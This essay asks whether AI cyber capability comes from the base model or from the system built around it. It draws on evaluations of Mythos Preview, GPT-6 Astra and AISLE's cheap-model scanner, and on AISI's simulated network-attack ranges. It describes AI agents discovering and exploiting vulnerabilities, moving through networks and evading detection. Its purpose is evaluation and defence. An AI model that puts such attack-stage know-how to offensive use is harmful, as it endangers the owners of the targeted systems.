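# What gives an actor an advantage in AI-assisted cyber capability

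## What AI does in cyber work and what goes into it

Some mistakes in software let an outsider read private data, crash a machine or take it over. Until recently, finding these weaknesses and then repairing or exploiting them was slow work for a small number of specialists. AI systems built on large language models now do much of this work for both defenders and attackers. People in the field disagree about what gives one company, government or criminal group an advantage over another in this work, and the current form of the disagreement dates from April 2026.

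On 7 April the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said had found thousands of serious weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered the model to selected companies and software maintainers for defensive use and set out no plan for a general release. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist at the security firm AISLE, replied within days in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, arguing that "the moat is the system, not the model". He meant that the lasting competitive advantage lies in the software and expertise around a model. His evidence was that cheap models anyone can download had recovered much of the analysis Anthropic presented.

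Both sides had a commercial interest in their position. Anthropic sells access to models, while AISLE, which played down the importance of the model, sells a security system that can run on several companies' models. AISLE's interests have since become less clear-cut, because the Canadian model developer Cohere completed its purchase of the firm on 13 November (Scott, 2026, *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*).

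### The stages of the work

Fort's main complaint was that Anthropic's announcement conflated several tasks: scanning a codebase, detecting a flaw, triaging it, patching it and developing an exploit. An attack on a real organisation also involves moving through its network.

An invented bug helps to distinguish these. Suppose a company shares files with its customers through an open-source program called Parcel, which has 1,000 source files. One function in Parcel copies the name of an incoming file into a space that holds 64 characters. The ordinary upload page rejects names longer than 60 characters, so names from that page always fit. Years later, another programmer added a feature for importing old archives, which calls the same function without checking anything. If an archive contains a 200-character name, the function writes past the end of the space and overwrites whatever Parcel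 keeps next to it in memory.

Scanning comes first, because nobody can study 1,000 files with equal care. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did it. Anthropic had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to hold an interesting bug, then started separate runs on the most promising files. Parcel's import feature would get a 5 because it reads data from strangers, while its list of colour settings would get a 1.

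Detection, or vulnerability discovery in the narrow sense, means looking at the right code and seeing what is wrong with it, which here is the missing length check.

Triage means sorting real and serious findings from false or minor ones. Two reports about Parcel could point to the same line of code, but the one saying that the import feature is open to attack would be correct, while the one saying the same of the upload page would be a false positive, because that page checks the length. The quickest way to check a report is to run Parcel on an archive with a very long name and see whether it crashes. Standard tools reliably catch memory errors like this one when the program runs, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them. (A mistake in Parcel's rules about who may open whose files wouldn't cause a crash, so somebody would have to judge it.) Even so, Anthropic hired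 professional contractors to validate its bug reports by hand before sending them to maintainers.

The patch is a short length check inside the copying function, written so that it still accepts old archives with legitimate long names. The slow part comes next, when Parcel's maintainers have to accept the patch and every company that runs Parcel has to install it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) observes that AI can compress much of an attacker's workflow into fewer steps, but that deploying patches and checking alerts are hard to compress because they require coordination across teams and care about side effects. AISLE says it judges itself by whether maintainers accept its work.

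Exploit development turns a known weakness into a working means of attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating this with discovery, and exploiting a flaw can be much harder than finding it. An overlong name might only crash Parcel, whereas a full exploit would use the overflow to make Parcel carry out the attacker's instructions despite the protections in modern systems. Many real flaws are never turned into working exploits. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that keeps virtual machines separate from their host computer, but could not produce a functional exploit for it.

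An attacker who takes over the Parcel server controls one machine, and usually not the one they want. Operating across a network means working from that machine towards the company's other systems, through many steps that depend on earlier ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network to test this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on that network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours.

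The two companies' claims of April 2026 conflict less than their headlines did, because they mostly concern different stages. Anthropic's researchers were most worried about exploits, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's ability to develop them as one of the primary reasons for its restricted release. Fort's evidence is mostly about detection. He grants that Mythos Preview may be ahead of other models in building exploits, but argues that defenders seldom need to build them. That is fair for patching but less so for triage, because a working exploit is the best proof that a finding is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false positives partly to this kind of proof.

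### What goes into the work

The base model is the trained AI model before anyone adds tools, instructions or surrounding software. In the case of the Parcel bug, it determines whether an AI that reads the copying function and the import feature concludes that a long name can get through.

A model alone only produces text. The scaffold (also called a harness) is the software that runs it as an agent. It opens files, starts Parcel in a sealed-off environment, returns each test result to the model and repeats the cycle. Anthropic used a simple scaffold. It gave each copy of the model one file to focus on and essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. At the end, it gave another copy the bug report and asked whether the bug was real and interesting.

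Curated context is the information that a person or program selects for the model to work from. Even an excellent model cannot tell from the copying function alone whether the flaw is real, because that depends on the code that calls the function. The problem becomes far easier if the model also sees the upload page, the import feature and a note that archives come from strangers. AISLE's published tests gave models the relevant function directly, often with hints. Fort accepts that this makes the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but adds that a good scaffold would narrow the search in much the same way.

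Embedded security expertise is specialists' knowledge built into a system's prompts, choice of targets, checks and procedures. For example, someone who has spent years finding software bugs knows that import features for old file formats are likely to contain them, and can write that into the scanning rules. The same person might also require that a test file crash the program before a bug is reported. Expertise and context overlap a good deal, since often only an expert knows which context to supply.

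The last factor is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If reading one Parcel file carefully takes 50,000 tokens, a single pass over all 1,000 files takes 50 million. At the price Anthropic announced for Mythos Preview, $25 per million input tokens, that pass costs $1,250, excluding output. At $0.11 per million, the price Fort gives for the smallest model in AISLE's tests, it costs $5.50.

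AISLE's own list of inputs differs slightly. Fort names four: the security expertise built into the scaffold and the organisation that runs it, and the model's intelligence per token, tokens per dollar and tokens per second. Intelligence per token is roughly the quality of the base model. Tokens per dollar determines how much searching a given sum buys. Tokens per second matters most when attackers and defenders are in a race, as they often are. When Parcel's maintainers publish their fix, for example, anyone who reads it can see where the flaw was, and companies that have not yet installed it are exposed. The organisation is on the list because people have to act on the findings, and a maintainer who receives many worthless AI-written reports will look first at those from a sender with a good record.

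Fort thinks Anthropic is maximising intelligence per token, and that the other inputs matter just as much and sometimes more. The list of inputs does not include permission to use a given model. That omission is natural for a firm that can choose freely among models, but for anyone whom a developer or government has shut out, access comes before the other inputs.

### Substitutes and complements

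Whether Fort is right depends on how the inputs combine. Two inputs are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable.

Cheap tokens can substitute for intelligence. Suppose a strong model spots the Parcel flaw in half of its readings of the right file, while a weak model spots it in one reading out of ten and costs a thirtieth as much. One strong reading has a 50% chance of success. The same money buys thirty weak readings, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If both models get thirty readings instead of one, the strong model's lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4. Fort's later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, takes this view. It calls the discovery of flaws "more like search than an IQ test" and compares it to sending a hundred competent people through a building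 to look for lost keys.

The arithmetic assumes that each reading has an independent chance of finding the flaw. If the weak model cannot follow the reasoning at all, repeated readings won't help. The arithmetic also leaves out triage, the work of separating real bugs from false alarms. Thirty readings of 1,000 files make 30,000 readings, and if 5% of them raise a false alarm, someone has to sort through 1,500 worthless reports to find one real bug. So cheap tokens can replace a strong model only for someone who already has good triage.

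Suppose a much larger program contains 100 flaws. A poor scaffold shows the model 10 of them with the surrounding code needed to judge them, and a good scaffold does this for 80. The weak model recognises 20% of the flaws it is shown, and the strong model recognises 60%.

| Flaws found, out of 100 | Poor scaffold | Good scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2 | 16 |
| Strong model | 6 | 48 |

The better model adds 4 findings with the poor scaffold and 32 with the good one, so model and scaffold are complements. A weak model in a good scaffold still produces more findings than a strong model in a poor one, 16 to 6, as AISLE argues. But the owner of the good scaffold also loses the most if it is refused the strong model. If model and scaffold were substitutes, a refusal would mainly mean spending more on tokens.

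Real tasks seem to fall between these cases, depending on their difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing when it runs to make up the difference. This trade has limits, since scores level off past a certain number of tokens and models trained with more computing score higher at any budget. Larger models also gain more from each extra token on hard, long tasks, while smaller ones gain more on easy tasks. The estimate is not specific to security work, but AISI's results on cyber tasks are partly consistent with it. Success rose steadily with the token budget, and about 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber problems were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute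 finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. The Parcel bug is an example, since an agent can test whether an archive crashes the program.

### Closed and open weights

Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and has customers send requests to its service, so it can refuse some users, watch for misuse and withdraw access later. Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview only because it is a closed-weight model.

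An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall it or see what users do with it. (AISI uses the stricter term "open-source" for models whose code and training data are also freely available.) Open-weight models appeal to defenders because no provider can switch off a system that runs on their own machines, a point Fort stresses, but attackers get the same assurance.

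### How researchers test these abilities

In a capture-the-flag task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". These tasks measure particular skills in isolation. Those in AISI's suite range in difficulty from technical non-expert to expert.

Exploit benchmarks give a model known vulnerabilities and measure whether it can turn them into attacks. Some count a crash as success. Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that this hides the difficult part, so they score each attempt on a ladder of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, they also report results for three set-ups: the same plain scaffold for every model, that scaffold with coaching during the attempt, and the tool made by the model's developer.

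A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish, so it tests whether the agent can sustain a long chain of steps. AISI tested Mythos Preview on ranges that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

These scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A small token budget can make a capable model look weak, and *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the testing company Irregular, recommends large budgets. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges.

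Discovery, the stage AISLE bases its case on, is the hardest to score. As of June 2026, the best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Much of the evidence therefore comes from counts of flaws that people have recorded in real software, and those counts rise when companies spend more on looking as well as when models improve.

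## The view that the base model decides

The number of flaws found depends on spending as well as on the model, so the case for the base model rests mainly on comparisons that changed the model and kept a simple set-up roughly the same. Anthropic has published several of these comparisons. Results on simulated networks from AISI, a government body that doesn't sell models, point the same way.

### What Anthropic found with a plain set-up

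Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that they had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software and had validated them all. They stress that the model worked "without task-specific tooling, custom scaffolding, or specialized prompting". It ran inside a simulated computer with the latest code of each project, some ordinary utilities and standard analysis tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program many random inputs and watch for crashes. Nobody told the model how to use these tools or where flaws tend to be.

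Fuzzers had already been running on some of these projects for years. Opus 4.6 found flaws there mostly by reading the code. On GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, it tried fuzzing and then analysing the code directly, but neither worked. It then read the project's change history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places in the code that still needed the same fix, as experienced human bug hunters also do.

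Finding a flaw in CGIF, a library for GIF images, required understanding its compression method. CGIF's code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is almost always true. Opus 4.6 identified when this fails and built a file that demonstrated the flaw. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests covering every line and branch of CGIF could still have missed it, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations.

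When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview in April, they used the same simple scaffold as in their earlier bug hunts and a prompt of about one paragraph. Two of their tests compare the new model directly with the old one.

The first used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to turn these into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. (The target was a stand-in for one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these were not complete attacks on the browser.)

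The other test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic gave each model one run per entry point and graded the worst crash it caused from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten separate, fully patched targets. Both models had the same number of runs, so extra attempts cannot explain Mythos Preview's better results.

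A better model also seems to need less human help. An outside research company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only with a person guiding it. Mythos Preview found the same flaw and exploited it with no help after the first request. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and had a complete working exploit by morning.

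If one paragraph of instructions is enough to get these results, the instructions can't be what is scarce, which is evidence against the view that an elaborate system is necessary. But the tests varied the model and kept the scaffold fixed, so they don't measure how much a better scaffold would have added.

Calling the scaffold "simple" also needs some qualification. It ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a commercial product with a good deal of engineering in it. The scaffold lacked knowledge specific to security, but Anthropic's staff supplied some of it in other ways. They had long experience with memory errors and concentrated on these partly because they knew how to check them. The contractors who validated the reports supplied more security knowledge.

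Money mattered as well. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

### Why general training raises cyber skill

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's abilities to find and exploit flaws "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do either.

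The Parcel bug from the previous section shows how this could happen. To spot it, a model has to work out what the copying function does with a long name and notice that the import feature never checks the length. A programmer who wants to extend the import feature without breaking it needs to know the same things. So training a model to write and repair ordinary software also trains it to see where software fails. Autonomy also helps with both kinds of work. On GhostScript, Opus 4.6 had to abandon two approaches that weren't working and think of a third, and long programming jobs require the same ability.

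If this view is right, a developer cannot easily build a model that is excellent at patching but poor at attacking. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account of its training, but some independent evidence supports it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's tests that same spring, and The Decoder reports that AISI sees the new capabilities as a byproduct of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If cyber skill follows general skill, two companies that train their models separately would be likely to reach similar levels at about the same time, while a secret technique at one of them would not explain the similarity well.

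AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the trend over a longer period. It estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI used a simple agent and capped every model at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models of different ages. In February 2026 it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

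The research non-profit METR makes similar estimates for software engineering in general, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. Similar growth rates are what we would expect if Anthropic's explanation is right, but they don't prove that one skill produces the other.

Some of the skill may come from memory. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, in a few cases the model referred to published walkthroughs of the same exploits. Partly for this reason, Carlini and colleagues put more weight on flaws that nobody had reported before, which a model cannot have memorised.

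### The Last Ones

The evidence so far mostly concerns single programs. The 32-step, 20-hour attack described earlier takes place on an AISI range called The Last Ones, which has four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The aim is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database.

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never completed all of them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Both models had 10 attempts and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the difference did not come from a larger token budget.

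AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that large jumps in capability do not always require a new model release. This comparison is especially useful for the view that the base model decides, because even the product's name stayed the same.

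GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5, and that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the much older Opus 4.5.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones is a weakly defended network, and AISI deliberately left a route through it for models to find. Its successor, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

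On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had led on The Last Ones months earlier.

| Model | Range | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
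| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

(An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

The newer of the two successful models was also much faster and cheaper to run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50.

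It is unclear whether AISI used the same scaffold throughout. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent in the original evaluation on The Last Ones as a standard "ReAct-style" agent, which writes out its reasoning, takes an action with a tool, reads the result and repeats. The agent had the usual security tools, and software condensed its record of the attempt when the record grew too long. If AISI improved this agent between April and December, some of the progress from one range to the next came from the scaffold.

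Comparisons within a single range are safer, and the two models' results on Zero Energy differ sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed there, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Prompting is part of the system around the model, so even this result leaves some room for the opposing view.

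### Objections to the range results

Neither range had a security team to detect and respond to intruders. Zero Energy had automated controls, but AISI's test could not show whether a model would escape notice on a live network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges published in June, suggests that this matters. Leading AI systems completed a fair share of its realistic attack tasks, but they behaved inconsistently from run to run, entered decoy systems and left warning signs when defences were active.

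Newer models have not obviously fixed this, and general progress in models does not seem to improve every cyber skill at once. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks that each isolate one skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% against 94% on simulated network attacks. On evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The newer model took OpenAI from total failure to total success on Zero Energy, but it brought almost no improvement in the skill that an active defender would test. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

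A configuration mistake in Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The result is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one, so AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

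AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, as it routinely does, to find out the most a model can do. That is the right choice for measuring a base model, but it limits what the results can show about who has an advantage. Members of the public who pay for GPT-6.2 Astra get it with safeguards on, and OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. Only people OpenAI has decided to trust can use the base model's full ability.

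The large token budgets are a weaker objection, because Opus 4.6 achieved much less than Mythos Preview with the same 100 million tokens. Scores do depend on the budget. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more tokens. A complete attack on Zero Energy cost a median of $168, which would not deter a serious criminal group.

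Some of the comparisons are uncertain because the number of runs is small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would still produce a gap at least as wide as the one between 3 and 6 successes about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but the results on The Last Ones would not establish it by themselves. The Zero Energy result is harder to attribute to chance, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed in all 12 runs only about once in 4,000 sets of 12 runs.

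### Why a better model may need less built around it

Much of a scaffold supplies something the model lacks. Suppose a specialist writes a rule that sends a weak model to Parcel's import feature, because import features for old formats often contain bugs. The rule is valuable as long as the model would otherwise waste time on the colour settings. But Mythos Preview could rank Parcel's files itself, and Opus 4.6 showed on GhostScript that it could use a project's history to get ideas about where to look. Having the rule is no longer much of an advantage once a model can work it out unaided.

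Zero Energy suggests this is also happening with tools. AISI says both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones were inadequate. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. A company that has spent a year writing such tools for its agent may find that the next model can produce them during the job.

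However capable the model is, somebody still has to give it a safe place to run Parcel, access to any private code and a budget. A scaffold may also keep improving results after the model no longer needs it. AISI says the models in its time-horizon tests could do more with stronger scaffolds than with the simple agent it used.

Anthropic, too, still treats scaffolds as useful. Some of its researchers built scaffolds that let Mythos Preview turn vulnerabilities into exploits without human involvement. Carlini and colleagues also advise companies without access to Mythos Preview to start designing scaffolds and procedures around the models they already have, to prepare for when models that capable are generally available.

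## The view that the system around the model decides

AISLE had been working this way since mid-2025, well before Anthropic recommended it. It ran its own discovery system on models that anyone could buy or download, and by April 2026 outside software projects had confirmed more than 180 of its findings. Fifteen were in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. AISLE used Anthropic's models among others, but Fort says they did not consistently beat the alternatives on the tasks that mattered most to his company.

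### AISLE's argument

Fort calls the ability of AI models in security work "jagged". A model that does well on one task can fail a similar one, and a larger, newer or more expensive model is not reliably better. If that is right, no single model is best for every task, and the advantage goes to whoever has a system that sends each task to a model that handles it well and catches that model's typical mistakes.

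The rest of the argument is about coverage. Few people can afford to run an expensive model on every file, so someone or something has to choose which files it reads. If Parcel's flaw were in the low-rated colour settings, the expensive model might never reach it, while a cheap model that reads all 1,000 files would at least have a chance of finding it. Fort expects that "a thousand adequate detectives" who search everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

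This only works if cheap models really are adequate, and Fort designed his experiments to find out.

### Three tests on cheap models

In each test, Fort showed a model a short piece of code and asked it one question. The models had no tools and could not run anything.

The first piece of code contained a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured prominently in its announcement. Like the Parcel bug, the flaw is a missing length check. Fort gave eight models the function and told them that the data and its length came from the network. All eight found the flaw and rated its severity high or critical. The smallest, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its parameters to process each token.

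The second test used the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which is much subtler. The code compares numbers that restart from zero when they get too big, like an old car's odometer, and the comparison gives the wrong result when two numbers are very far apart. A correct answer requires spotting this error and a separate missing check, then working out that the two together can crash the machine. Fort gave an A+ to GPT-OSS-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, for recovering the whole chain of reasoning and proposing essentially the fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, described this code as "robust to such scenarios" and got an F.

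For the third test, Fort asked more than 25 models about a harmless program from a well-known set of security exercises. The program shuffles a list and ends up putting a fixed word into a database command, but it appears to insert the user's text directly, which would let the user tamper with the database. The right answer is that the code is safe for now, but only by accident. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 got this right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every version of GPT-4.1 got it wrong. Fort describes the pattern as close to inverse scaling, with small models outperforming large ones.

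Fort's full results support a weaker claim, that a small model can clearly beat a big one on a particular exercise, but one exercise can't establish a trend. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right all three times, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong all three times. Of thirteen Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6, the newest Opus in the test, passed clearly. (Fort's main text counts every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 as a failure, but his table gives three of them partial or borderline passes.) He first ran the test in May 2025, and he thinks the exercise was almost certainly in the training data of large models.

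### The patched version

After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and ran both versions through his models, up to three times each. Every model found the flaw in the original code on every run. On the repaired code, the six models with three runs each raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The usual argument for a false alarm was that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative length, but FreeBSD stores the length in a form that can't be negative.

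| Model | FreeBSD flaw | Repaired FreeBSD code, correct runs | OpenBSD flaw | Harmless program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Found | 3 of 3 | A+ | Wrong |
| Kimi K2 | Found | 0 of 3 | A− | Right |
| Gemma 4 31B | Found | 0 of 1 | B+ | Wrong |
| DeepSeek R1 | Found | 0 of 3 | B− | Right |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Found | Not tested | C+ | Wrong |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Found | 0 of 3 | C | Right |
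| Codestral 2508 | Found | 1 of 3 | D | Wrong |
| Qwen3 32B | Found | 2 of 3 | F | Right in 3 of 4 runs |

A program that called all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. The models did more than that, since they pointed to the missing check and worked out roughly how much space was left. But GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called the code vulnerable every time, whether or not the flaw was there. On this evidence, those three models can't tell whether the flaw is present, though they can explain it when it is.

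Fort takes the result as support for his thesis, because a model that raises false alarms needs a system around it to catch them. The result does show that cheap models need such a system, but the tests didn't include one, so they don't show that it can make those models good enough.

### What the models did not have to do

The models did not have to find the right function, and the hints that Fort gave them could be generous. For the OpenBSD flaw, the hint was to consider "wraparound behavior", which is the hard part of that flaw. Even with the hint, only one model in eight recovered the whole chain. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compares this to pulling the needle out of the haystack before the search begins. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the same function without the hint, eight times each, and none of them recovered all the parts of the flaw more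 than twice. (They did even worse when they had to read the whole file.)

Fort replies that a good scaffold would supply the same context. This is convincing for the function, since any scanner can split a program into functions and show them to a model one at a time. The hint is harder to supply. A scaffold built without knowledge of the flaw would have to prompt the model about wraparound wherever code compares numbers of this kind. A specialist would have to think of that rule, and most of the places it flagged would be fine. Fort's tests don't show whether a cheap model could check all of those places and still pick out the bad one.

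These tests also don't establish that there is no best model. Fort did not test Mythos Preview, and the eight models he tried on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws were all cheap. Their rankings changed from task to task, but a leading model could still beat all of them on every task. Each OpenBSD grade came from a single answer, so luck may explain some of the differences.

Semgrep offers better evidence for jaggedness, though it disagrees with AISLE about the rest. When Semgrep showed models just the relevant function, Gemini 3.1 Pro spotted the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts and missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight. DeepSeek R1 identified at least part of the OpenBSD flaw every time, though it sometimes then concluded that the code was safe, and it pointed to the FreeBSD flaw in only about half of its attempts. A reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

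The strongest models may be jagged too. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers flaws that let one user open another user's records, like the mistake in Parcel's access rules mentioned earlier. Mythos came 15th out of 17 set-ups for the share of known flaws it found. An open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run beat it on that measure and on the share of reports that were correct. The comparison is imperfect because Semgrep used an AI judge to score Mythos and automatic matching to score the others, and because Mythos was running inside a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

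### A scanner that reads every file

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection about hints by building nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple program that sends every file in a project through the same three stages. First, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where it takes in data from outside. The model then looks for flaws, using the briefing and some worked examples of common memory errors. In the last stage, it reviews each finding several times and can search the rest of the project for evidence, before a final call to a model decides whether the finding is valid. The program never runs the code it checks.

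Fort first tried it on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, without identifying the vulnerable function. GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, Qwen3 32B found it in one, and the other three models found it in two each. On the repaired file, the six models falsely reported this flaw once in 18 runs.

When Fort simply asked GPT-OSS-20b about the function, it found the flaw in all three runs but also raised a false alarm in all three. Inside nano-analyzer, it found the flaw in two of three runs and raised no false alarms about it. The model was the same, so the system had supplied the ability to tell broken code from repaired code. Three runs is a small sample, and Fort counted only false alarms about this flaw, so the scanner could still have raised false alarms about other things.

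Nano-analyzer evidently reported many false findings on a larger target. Fort ran it over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, using GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest and cheapest model OpenAI offered. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own triage. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores more closely, using coding assistants. Some were real, though Fort gives no exact number. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old.

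Fort says the model calls for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD, and all the benchmark runs cost under $100 in total. That is very cheap for finding new bugs in a heavily studied operating system, and it is good evidence for the coverage argument. But the figure doesn't include the work of the people at AISLE who decided which of the surviving findings to believe.

Fort expects nano-analyzer to miss most of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system found, which are harder to detect. He picked one that it could detect fairly reliably and compared models on it. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, while the much cheaper GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano each found it in one of three. All three models used the same scanner, so the better model made the difference in this case. Fort also reported some possible new bugs in OpenBSD, but he does not claim that nano-analyzer rediscovered the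 27-year-old flaw.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a researcher outside AISLE who teaches a paid course on this kind of work, describes running the scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card. The scanner failed to report the famous flaw with either model at first. Gemma 4 31B cited a length check that wasn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the flaw, but the triage rounds gave conflicting verdicts and the scanner dropped it.

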